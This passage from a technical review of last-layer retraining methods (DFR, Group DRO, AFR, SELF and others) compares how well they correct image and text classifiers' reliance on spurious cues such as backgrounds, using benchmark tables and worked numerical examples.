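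Swapping the background for another natural one reduces this problem, and control edits help measure what remains. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) compares the effect of each edit with that of edits known to be irrelevant, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. If swapping one lake for another changes the scores as much as swapping a lake for a forest, the test is measuring the effect of editing rather than the network's reliance on the background. Alavi also recommends checking a sample of edits by hand, because automatic editors sometimes alter the object itself, and a network that changes its answer after the bird has been redrawn may be behaving correctly.

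Adding a cue to test images can give especially clear evidence that a model relies on it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. They put a similar transparent watermark on every validation image. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, which may have happened because the watermark damaged the images. But damage can't explain why its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

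Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested DFR by comparing each network's predicted probabilities on an image with those on a matched image without the cue. They scaled the difference so that zero means the cue has no remaining influence. On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%, but this measure fell only from 0.89 to 0.61. On UrbanCars, a set of composite car photographs, it fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Wang and Lu defined the measure for their own method, which edits a network's internal activations, so the direction of these changes is easier to interpret than their size. Still, the background clearly affected the repaired networks' probabilities, even where it no longer changed the predicted class.

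The same approach could settle the puzzle about skin lesions. Someone could add patches to images of both benign and malignant lesions and compare each edited image with its original. Scores in both classes should move towards "benign" if the network still associates patches with benign lesions, and towards "malignant" if it has learned to recognise edited images.

### Several biases at once

Waterbirds has one known misleading cue, but real photographs can have many. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test networks on two. The network classifies a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training set, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two cues vary independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images.

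Worst-group accuracy focuses on that rare case, so Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy drops below the training-mix average when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. The table converts these drops back into accuracies.

| Images | Ordinary training | DFR, both cues labelled | DFR, only background labelled | DFR, only object labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
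| Training mix | 97.6% | 89.7% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Only background misleads | 82.3% | 79.0% | 87.6% | 78.3% |
| Only object misleads | 86.4% | 82.8% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Both mislead | 28.4% | 44.5% | 38.5% | 32.5% |

Balancing the retraining set for the background alone lowered accuracy on images where the object misleads, and balancing it for the object alone lowered accuracy on images where the background misleads. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole. Accuracy on images where both cues mislead rose every time, so someone who checked only this worst case would have missed the harm.

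The gaps can also be misleading, because they can shrink while accuracy falls. With both cues labelled, the gap for backgrounds shrank from 15.3 to 10.7 points, although accuracy on the images used to measure it fell from 82.3% to 79.0%, because average accuracy fell further.

Alavi's explanation fits the earlier toy example, in which the core reading had a weight of 2.197 and the background 2.944. Suppose we add an object cue with the same weight as the background. When only the background misleads, the total for the correct class is 2.197 + 2.944 − 2.944 = 2.197, and the network is right. If a repair then removes the weight on the object, the total becomes 2.197 − 2.944 = −0.747, and the network is wrong, because the object had happened to cancel out the background. When both cues mislead, the same repair improves the total from −3.691 to −0.747. Alavi proves for a simplified linear model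 that removing reliance on one more cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in particular groups.

Edit tests can also miss a model's reliance on a pair of cues. If the core feature contributes 1 to the score and two cues contribute 0.8 each, reversing either cue leaves the score positive, but reversing both makes it negative. Counting changed predictions after single edits would therefore show no reliance on either cue. Measuring the change in the score, or reversing both cues together, would reveal it.

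### What a sound evaluation reports

A full table of group accuracies before and after the repair is the most useful result to publish, with the number of test images and an uncertainty interval for each group. Readers can then calculate whichever minimum, average or fairness measure they need. The researchers should also state every way they used group labels, including to choose settings, and should make all such choices without using the test images. If false alarms are a serious problem, precision matters too, calculated for the mix of cases the network will process in use.

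Paired edits, with a control edit for comparison, should test the cue that the repair targeted and at least one other plausible cue. For the skin lesions, it would also have helped to compare the repaired network with the original network after moving only the original's cut-off so that it favoured neither class. Any improvement over that adjusted network would have to come from the new weights.

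## How does it compare with retraining the whole network?

Before DFR, researchers who wanted to raise worst-group accuracy usually changed how they trained the whole network. The best-known method of this kind is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss, Group DRO adjusts every weight in the network to minimise

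max over g of L(g)

where L(g) is the average loss in group g. Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a multiplier for each group, raises it while that group's loss is high, and trains on the weighted sum of all the losses.

In a large network, this has little effect by itself. After ordinary training, the network already classifies every Waterbirds training image correctly, so no group has a high loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or stopped training early, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the rare images. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a setting. This term doesn't change the gradient of the loss, but it raises the multipliers of small groups. On Waterbirds, the term is about eight times as large for waterbirds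 on land as for landbirds on land.

### Four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with Group DRO on two image datasets and two text datasets, using a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and the language model BERT for text. In the fourth dataset, CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or not. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions one of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim". The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

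| | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO on three of the datasets and scores 3 points lower on MultiNLI. Both methods lower average accuracy, DFR by 0.7 to 4.9 points and Group DRO by 1.4 to 4.6, and neither has the smaller drop on every dataset.

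Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, and for the validation set to choose its settings. DFR needs them only for the validation set, but it uses that set to fit the output layer as well as to tune it. The validation set can be large. MultiNLI's has 82,462 sentence pairs, 40% as many as the training set, but each balanced subset contains only 3,678 of them because the smallest group has 613.

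Another method in the comparison, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), uses the same labels as DFR. It uses the labelled validation set to predict group labels for the training set, then trains the whole network with those predictions. SSA did better than DFR on CelebA (89.8%) and MultiNLI (76.6%), worse on Waterbirds (89.0%), and about the same on CivilComments (69.9%). So retraining the whole network had no consistent advantage when both methods had the same information about groups.

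DFR had lower worst-group accuracy than Group DRO on all four datasets when both methods used the same data. In this version, Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data and kept the validation set for tuning. DFR's worst-group accuracy was then 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments. The original result therefore depends partly on fitting the new layer to held-out examples.

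DFR is also much cheaper in computing time, because choosing settings for Group DRO means training the whole network several times.

### Retraining more layers on the balanced data

Group DRO and DFR differ in their data and objective as well as in which layers they train. To isolate the effect of the layers, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different parts of the network on the same group-balanced validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

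| Part trained on the balanced data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| Whole network, from random weights | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Whole network, from ImageNet weights | 89.3% | 84.4% |

Accuracy falls as more layers are retrained, probably because the balanced set is too small for a network to learn good features from scratch. The last row is the fairest test of retraining the whole network, since that network starts from useful features. Its accuracy is within 4 points of that from retraining only the output layer, even though it was never trained on the much larger biased set.

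Neither whole-network test started from the biased network, so we can't tell from these results whether fine-tuning all of its weights on the balanced data, with a low learning rate, would match or beat training a new output layer.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested retraining only the output layer on networks trained on ImageNet, where the misleading cues occur naturally. To test the effect of backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, a subset with nine broad classes and 45,000 training images. They first fitted an output layer on the original images, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. This network scored 92% on objects against a black background but 86% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so the backgrounds interfered with recognition.

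Fitting the output layer on images with random backgrounds improved accuracy on such images, on isolated objects, and on objects pasted onto paintings. Mixing in an equal number of original images preserved most of the accuracy on ordinary photographs. The small remaining loss is unsurprising, because backgrounds in ordinary photographs help to predict the class. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, the improvement was small even with all 45,000 images. ImageNet-R is difficult mostly because the styles are unfamiliar, and relying less on backgrounds doesn't help much with that.

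The texture experiment includes a direct comparison with training the whole network. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify objects by their surface texture, where people go by shape. To measure this, researchers use images in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of these images that a model classifies by shape. ("Bias" here means a preference, and in this case a desirable one.)

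Stylised ImageNet replaces the textures in ImageNet photographs with those of paintings, so texture no longer helps to predict the class. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the output layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on these images and compared it with networks all of whose layers were trained on them.

| What was trained, and on which images | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on corrupted images |
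|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Output layer, stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Whole network, stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Output layer, both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Whole network, both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

Retraining only the output layer raised shape bias by 12.6 points, so the ordinary encoder must hold some shape information that the original layer underused. Training the whole network on the same images raised shape bias by 60 points. The difference has to come from the encoder, since a linear layer can only reweight what the encoder provides. The ordinary encoder may represent shape too weakly, or it may mix shape with texture in ways that a linear layer can't undo, but the experiment doesn't show which.

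The gap in shape bias nearly disappears when the training data includes ordinary photographs. Training the whole network on both kinds of image gave a shape bias of only 34.7%, against 30.6% for the output layer alone. A network evidently keeps relying on texture when it is useful for half of the images, even if every weight can change. Training the whole network still improved accuracy more on images with noise, blur and other corruptions, by 5.9 points compared with 0.9 for the output layer.

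Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the output layer largely determines shape bias. They point to a network that other researchers had trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs. It did better than an ordinary network on several other tests, which suggests that it had learned better shape features, but its shape bias was just 20.5%. The fine-tuning could have changed the encoder too, so this is only weak evidence about the output layer.

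### A comparison with very few examples

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reaches a less favourable result for DFR. It compares five methods for correcting a biased network when rare examples are extremely scarce. There are five datasets:

| Dataset | What the network must classify | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
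| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets each come in two versions, which makes nine test cases. In the first version, the cue matches the label for 98% of the images in each class. In the second, the cue appears in half of one class's images and 2% of the other's. Each version has 800 training images, with eight in each rare group. The networks are ResNet-18s trained from random weights, without the ImageNet pretraining that Kirichenko and colleagues used.

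Besides DFR and Group DRO, the study tests three methods that use techniques for explaining a network's decisions. One, P-ClArC, estimates the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue, removes it, and fine-tunes the layers that follow. Another, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone but penalizes predictions that change along that direction.

The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training images. An image generator edits each photograph until the biased network's prediction changes. A human expert then checks whether the true class has changed. If only the cue has changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. This adds images to the rare groups without requiring group labels.

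Averaging the published results over the nine cases gives the following ranking.

| Method | Mean of the four group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

DFR ranks last among the corrections. But in most cases it had only 32 images to fit the output layer, all from the training set. The study also continued training the old layer without an L1 penalty, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues fit a new layer with one. Because the biased network already classified the 32 images perfectly, there was almost no loss to reduce and the weights barely moved.

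DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially got 81.6% of them right. Mean group accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD's 83.9%, and worst-group accuracy reached 70.8%, the highest of any method. DFR also had the best mean group accuracy on one version of Camelyon17, despite using only 32 images.

DFR and CFKD, the top-ranked method, both retrained only the output layer in these experiments, starting from the same biased networks. On the version of Squares with the stronger correlation, DFR raised the mean of the group accuracies from 51.1% to 52.1%, while CFKD raised it to 94.5%. The frozen encoder must therefore have contained enough information about the small square for a linear layer to classify it well. DFR lacked suitable data and a fitting procedure that could use it. The *Reproducibility study* instead suggests that DFR is limited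 by changing only the output layer. On Squares, for example, it suggests that the brightness of the foreground and background might be easier to separate in earlier layers.

CFKD's high ranking also needs qualification. The study replaced the human expert with a second network trained on data with equal groups, so CFKD used information that the other methods lacked. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also developed CFKD. Each test case started from a single biased network, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

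Group DRO updated all the layers and used all 800 training images, but it beat DFR on mean group accuracy in only five of the nine cases. Its average advantage in worst-group accuracy was larger, at 12.5 points. Group DRO also has little loss left to reduce when it is applied to a network that has already memorised the training images.

### Adding a fairness penalty

Overfitting is also the main problem when researchers train a whole network to treat protected groups equally. Mao and colleagues tried to avoid it by combining DFR with a fairness penalty. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA and fitted the new output layer on 1,569 images from each group. The penalty, which they added to the usual loss, was a multiple of the gaps between men's and women's false positive and false negative rates. They computed these gaps from the predicted probabilities so that gradient descent could reduce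 them.

They compared retraining the output layer with both the penalty and balanced data to training the whole network under the same kind of penalty. They also tried retraining the output layer without the penalty, without balanced data, and without either. The table shows the equalised-odds difference (lower is better) and a weighted accuracy on the test set.

| What was trained | Difference on training data | Difference on test data | Test accuracy |
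|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 points | 49.9 points | 91.4% |
| Output layer, unbalanced data, no penalty | 30.8 | 32.7 | 91.3% |
| Output layer, balanced data, no penalty | 10.0 | 20.7 | 90.8% |
| Output layer, unbalanced data, with penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 90.1% |
| Output layer, balanced data, with penalty | 3.1 | 10.7 | 89.2% |

The fully retrained network classified every training image correctly, so its error rates for men and women were both zero and the penalty had no difference to reduce. On new images, the two error rates were very different. An output layer trained on a frozen encoder can't fit the training data as closely, so the penalty continued to have an effect, though this approach lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

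The same happened when Mao and colleagues minimised the loss of the worst group. Retraining the whole network gave 100% worst-group accuracy on the training data but 39.3% on the test data, whereas retraining only the output layer gave 80.3% on the test data. Group DRO uses the same objective, and Kirichenko and colleagues list it at 88.9% on CelebA. The whole network's poor result therefore probably reflects weak regularisation, though the two studies also used networks of different sizes.

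The UTKFace task is to predict whether someone is over 35, with gender as the protected attribute. Retraining only the output layer, with balancing and a penalty, gave an equalised-odds difference of 2.6 points, compared with 14.1 for retraining the whole network. Accuracy was 78.1% for the output layer and 80.4% for the whole network.

Retraining other parts of the network can also work. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on the balanced data, with the penalty. This avoided the overfitting for every block except the input layer, and the first block after the input layer usually did best. Limiting how much of the network can change may matter more than retraining the last layer specifically.

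### Networks fine-tuned on only some classes

An even smaller correction to the output can sometimes recover abilities that fine-tuning seems to have destroyed. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all the weights of networks that could recognise many classes, using images in a new style from only some of those classes. For example, they fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet photographs with sketches of half the classes, then tested it on sketches of all of them. Accuracy on the classes absent from fine-tuning fell sharply.

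The fine-tuned network rarely predicted the absent classes because it gave the fine-tuned classes much higher scores. The encoder was not the cause. Mai and colleagues tested it separately by averaging its representations of each class on held-out images and assigning each test image to the class with the nearest average. On drawings and sketches of ImageNet classes, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% afterwards. The complete network also remained good at telling the absent classes apart when they were the only options.

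This happens because no fine-tuning image belongs to an absent class. Training lowers the scores of all absent classes by similar amounts, which largely preserves their order. Adding one constant to all their scores can therefore undo much of the damage. The table shows accuracy on the absent classes for the drawings and sketches, VTAB (a collection of image-recognition datasets), and Office-Home (images of everyday objects in several styles).

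| | Drawings and sketches | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.8% | 57.4% | 65.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 3.5% | 39.1% | 22.4% |
| With constant from average score gap | 30.5% | 48.2% | 44.9% |
| With constant from simulated absence | 54.0% | 67.8% | 63.1% |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 69.8% | 81.3% | 82.9% |

Both constants come from the fine-tuning data alone. The first is the average gap between the scores of the absent classes and the scores of the fine-tuned classes that are wrong for each image. For the second, Mai and colleagues treated some fine-tuned classes as absent and looked for the constant that balanced accuracy between those classes and the rest.

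Choosing the constant involves a trade-off, because raising the absent classes' scores lowers accuracy on the others. On VTAB, the second constant lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned classes from 86.4% to 47.1% and overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%. A constant chosen using the test data raised overall accuracy to 69.3%, which shows how much a better choice could improve it.

The correction changes only b, so it can offset a preference for certain classes but not a network's reliance on a background.

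Mai and colleagues also compared fine-tuning the whole network with freezing the original encoder and training only the output layer on the available classes. They varied the added constant, plotted accuracy on the fine-tuned classes against accuracy on the absent ones, and measured the area under the curve. On the drawings and sketches, the area was 0.439 with the whole network fine-tuned and 0.218 with only the output layer trained. On Office-Home, the areas were 0.632 and 0.595. Fine-tuning the encoder made the uncorrected predictions much worse for the absent classes, but adapting it to the new style also produced useful features that the frozen encoder lacked.

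## What data does the repair need, and where does its gain come from?

DFR needs group labels for the examples it retrains on. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried retraining without them. They split each training set at random, trained the whole network on 95% of it, and fitted a new output layer to the other 5%. Both stages sampled every class equally often, but neither balanced the groups. A random 5% is as skewed as the rest, so the new layer was trained on data with the same spurious correlation as the old one. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of these two-stage networks with that of a network trained in one stage on all the data.

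| | One stage, all the data | Two stages, 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 64.4% |

Accuracy rose by 7.8 points on CelebA and 20.5 on CivilComments, with no extra data or labels. LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" and left the cause open.

### Neural collapse and maximum margins

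Hill and colleagues first suspected that held-out data helps because of neural collapse. Late in training, a network's representations of the training images in each class can cluster around the class average. In a skewed dataset, the largest group dominates that average, so the waterbird average would mostly reflect waterbirds on water. An output layer that separates such averages would rely on the background. Representations of held-out images don't collapse this way, because the network never trained on those images, so a new layer fitted to them might classify the rare groups better.

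The usual measure of collapse compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse gives a value of zero.

Hill and colleagues trained networks on the four benchmarks for more than three times the usual number of steps. NC₁ fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, without approaching zero. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

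This test may understate how much the output layer's inputs collapse. For ResNet-50, the measured vectors had 100,352 entries, which matches 2,048 features at each of 49 image positions. The output layer receives averages over those positions, and the averages could collapse more than the individual values.

The other half of the hypothesis concerned margins. An example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, and a maximum-margin classifier makes the smallest margin as large as possible. When two classes are separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss without a penalty slowly turns the weights towards those of this classifier. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, under some conditions, the maximum-margin classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy.

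The new output layers had not converged even after ten times the usual number of steps. This fits the theory, in which the distance to the limit can shrink as slowly as log log t / log t after t steps. The smallest margin in a group also predicted the group's test accuracy poorly. The correlations were below 0.3 on Waterbirds, around 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments, though they came from only three training runs per dataset.

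### Varying the balance directly

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out set is better balanced than the training set. They defined the group ratio as the size of a class's minority group divided by the size of its majority group. They discarded examples to set this ratio to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 in the training set and, separately, in the held-out set, while keeping the classes equal in size and the total amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they added the held-out examples to the ordinarily trained network's training data.

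Retraining the output layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set had the higher ratio, and did harm when that set had the lower one. Retraining only this layer at a given ratio also gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio, and the match was closest on CivilComments.

The worst-group accuracies of the two kinds of network had an average correlation of 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments, about 0.75 on CelebA and about 0.80 on MultiNLI. A correlation only shows that two accuracies rise and fall together, so the direct comparison of their levels is better evidence.

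Equal group sizes aren't always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio of group sizes approached 1, and Hill and colleagues cite other work in which the best mix for that dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share.

Hill and colleagues attribute the free lunch to a weak baseline, the one-stage networks in the comparison. Sampling a rare class more often can work badly when all the weights are being trained. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues' one-stage network scored 60.2% with this sampling and 63.8% without it. Fitting a linear layer to fixed representations is more stable, so the second stage could benefit from balanced classes even though the first had not.

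When Hill and colleagues left the classes unbalanced in both stages, retraining did not clearly beat ordinary training on any of the four datasets. With balanced classes, it usually only matched the best one-stage network. Three combinations of balancing methods beat that network by at least one standard deviation. But Hill and colleagues tried 16 combinations on each dataset, with three runs of each, so a few such results could be due to chance.

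### What class balancing does to the groups

LaBonte and colleagues also retrained output layers on half of each validation set, without taking any data from the first stage. The table shows worst-group accuracy for three ways of sampling those examples, along with the smallest group's share of the data, calculated from the group counts.

| | Smallest group, as found | Smallest group, classes balanced | Accuracy, no balancing | Accuracy, classes balanced | Accuracy, groups balanced |
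|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 18.6% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes does nearly as well as balancing the groups when it also makes the groups nearly equal. In the Waterbirds validation set, half the birds of each type are already on each background, so equal classes mean equal groups. On CivilComments, each of the four groups ends up with 19% to 31% of the data. On CelebA, blond men still make up only 3% of the data, and accuracy is 13 points lower than with balanced groups. MultiNLI's classes are equal from the start, so balancing them changes nothing.

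If the classes are balanced, even a few examples from a rare group can greatly raise worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues started with 92 CelebA images from each group and replaced some of the blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with all 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23 and 61.1% with only two or three. Ordinary training gave 44.1%.

### Finding rare examples by disagreement

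For datasets like CelebA and MultiNLI, LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF). Its most successful version selects the held-out examples on which the final network's predicted probabilities differ most from those of a copy saved early in training. It needs class labels only for those examples, and it adjusts the existing output layer to fit them.

Examples on which two networks disagree tend to come from rare groups. Suppose one network gives the core feature (the bird) a weight of 2 and the spurious feature (the background) a weight of 3, and the other network reverses these weights. If both features point to "waterbird", both networks compute a score of 5. If the background points the other way, the scores are −1 and +1. The networks disagree only about the bird on the unusual background, regardless of which network relies more on backgrounds. LaBonte and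 colleagues prove a version of this for linear models that give the two features the same total weight.

With at most 500 newly labelled examples, SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI. All four are within about 3 points of the results with balanced groups.

Group balance explains only part of this success. On CelebA, 2% of the selected images showed blond men. Selecting the images with the highest loss raised this share to 25%, which is perfect balance, but accuracy was about the same, at 83.0%. Even a random selection reached 80.2%, though results varied widely between runs.

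On CivilComments, 51% of the highest-loss comments came from the worst group, yet training on them gave only 62.7%. The adjusted layer still misclassified nearly all of those comments. Their labels may have been wrong, or the encoder may have represented them too poorly for any linear layer to classify. So the choice of examples within each group matters as well as the number.

### Weighting examples by the network's errors

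Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keep all the held-out examples and give more weight to those the network gets wrong. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains the network on 80% of the training set and runs it on the remaining 20%. It then fits the output layer to that 20%, multiplying the loss on each example i by a fixed weight:

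weight of i = β exp(−γpᵢ) / (sum of β exp(−γpⱼ) over all examples j)

Here pᵢ is the probability the original network gave to the correct class. β is one divided by the number of examples in that class, which balances the classes. γ controls how much extra weight badly predicted examples get. A separate penalty keeps the new output layer close to the old one.

If 95 of 100 held-out waterbirds are on water and have p = 0.95, and the other five are on land and have p = 0.10, each bird on land gets exp(0.85γ) times the weight of a bird on water.

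| γ | Relative weight of each bird on land | Land birds' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 22% |
| 3.46 | 19 | 50% |
| 10 | 4,915 | 99.6% |

At γ = 3.46, the two groups count equally, although no one labelled the backgrounds. At γ = 10, the new layer learns almost entirely from five images. Qiu and colleagues measure this concentration of weight with the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, it falls from 100 at γ = 0 to 19 at γ = 3.46 and 5 at γ = 10.

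On the real Waterbirds data, γ = 4.4 gave landbirds on land 23% of the weight, landbirds on water 15%, and each group of waterbirds 31%. As Hill and colleagues point out, γ = 0 reduces AFR to class-balanced retraining, so any further gain must come from giving more weight to badly predicted examples.

AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds and 73.4% on MultiNLI, within about 3 points of DFR. On CelebA, it was 82.0%, compared with DFR's 88.3%. The network also does badly on blond women, who outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1, so any γ that gives blond men enough weight gives blond women too much weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate neural network to find weights that would balance the groups using only the predictions and class labels. This also failed on CelebA, apparently because the predictions don't contain the information needed to tell the groups apart. Retraining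 on the same held-out images with weights based on true group labels gave 86%.

AFR still needs some group labels to choose γ. With a short, fixed training schedule, γ = 2 gave 81.1% on CelebA and 76.2% on Waterbirds, while γ = 8 gave 61.0% and 84.1%. But a few labels can be enough. With five labelled Waterbirds images, AFR came close to its best result, whereas DFR fitted to five images did worse than ordinary training.

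*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) weights examples by the network's uncertainty as well as its errors. A correctly classified example gets a weight of 1, and a misclassified one gets a weight equal to its uncertainty. Uncertainty can't exceed 1 in this method, so misclassified examples never get more weight than correctly classified ones, although the paper says they do. The formula instead reduces the weight of confident errors, which may be mislabelled. Class-balanced sampling, which the method also uses, therefore probably contributes much to its 84.4% on CelebA.

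The same paper compares AFR and DFR on chest X-rays, with race and gender as the spurious attributes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% with ordinary training to 72.4% with AFR and 72.7% with DFR, but average accuracy fell from 90.8% to below 79% with both.

Some newer methods still use group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder without them but fits the output layer to group-balanced validation data. It does this for several encoders saved during training and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy after the repair, rather than before it.

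### Why the retraining data should be new

AFR would do little on examples that the encoder has already trained on. After ordinary training, the network gives the correct class a probability p close to 1 for nearly every training example, so the weights within each class would be almost equal. If every p lay between 0.99 and 1, the largest weight at γ = 4.4 would be less than 5% above the smallest. On new images, AFR can use the network's mistakes to identify examples that contradict the spurious correlation.

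LaBonte and colleagues directly tested retraining on reused data, with balanced classes throughout. The held-out results here come from the best of four ways of splitting the training set, so they differ from those in the first table.

| | One stage | New layer, reused training data | New layer, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 71.0% | 77.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
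| CivilComments | 60.2% | 61.9% | 77.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 67.0% | 63.0% |

Reusing the training data changed worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on every dataset, probably because the encoder had memorised that data. If it has learned to recognise each of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, an output layer can classify them without using features that carry over to other waterbirds. Reused data is more useful when the groups are balanced, as in the version of DFR that Kirichenko and colleagues ran on the training set, but held-out data still did better.

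MultiNLI is the exception. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that its first stage requires as much data as possible, so holding some back does harm. But worst-group accuracy also fell, to 64.7%, when they trained the encoder on the full training set and took the held-out examples from the validation set, and lost training data can't explain that drop. Hill and colleagues' account fits better, because the held-out examples were as skewed as the training set and so did not train the new layer to rely less on negation words.

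### How much weight should rare examples get?

Once the rare examples are known, we still have to decide how much to weight them. The equations behind Stromberg and colleagues' weighting formula, given earlier, also predict the error rates. The next table shows these predictions for the same case as before, a rare class with 20% of the data and a ratio of features to examples (δ) of 0.2. The average of each class lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes.

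| Correction | Error on rare class | Error on common class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Conventional weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7, from the formula | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Subsampling the common class | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Subsampling equalises the errors but hardly helps the rare class. It discards 60% of the examples, which raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5, so the output layer fits more of the noise.

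Compared with the conventional weight, the larger weight lowers the rare class's error only slightly and raises the common class's error by 1.4 points. Stromberg and colleagues prove that their weight minimises the worse of the two errors, but the proof assumes that raising the weight on a class always lowers its error, which isn't always true in their equations. With δ = 0.3, the formula gives a weight of 13 and an error of 8.4% in both classes, whereas a weight of 4 gives errors of 7.9% and 5.2%. A very large weight makes the layer depend on a few noisy examples, much as a large γ does in AFR.

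Applying the formula also requires deciding how many features to count. Stromberg and colleagues found that three combinations of features captured 99% of the variation in a ResNet-34's representations of CelebA, so they set the number to 3. The task was to recognise straight hair, which 21% of the images show. With 20 retraining images, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of the conventional 3.8. With 1,000 images, the two weights are almost the same. In tests with 20 images, the larger weight gave a much lower worst-class error, though it didn't match the best weight exactly.

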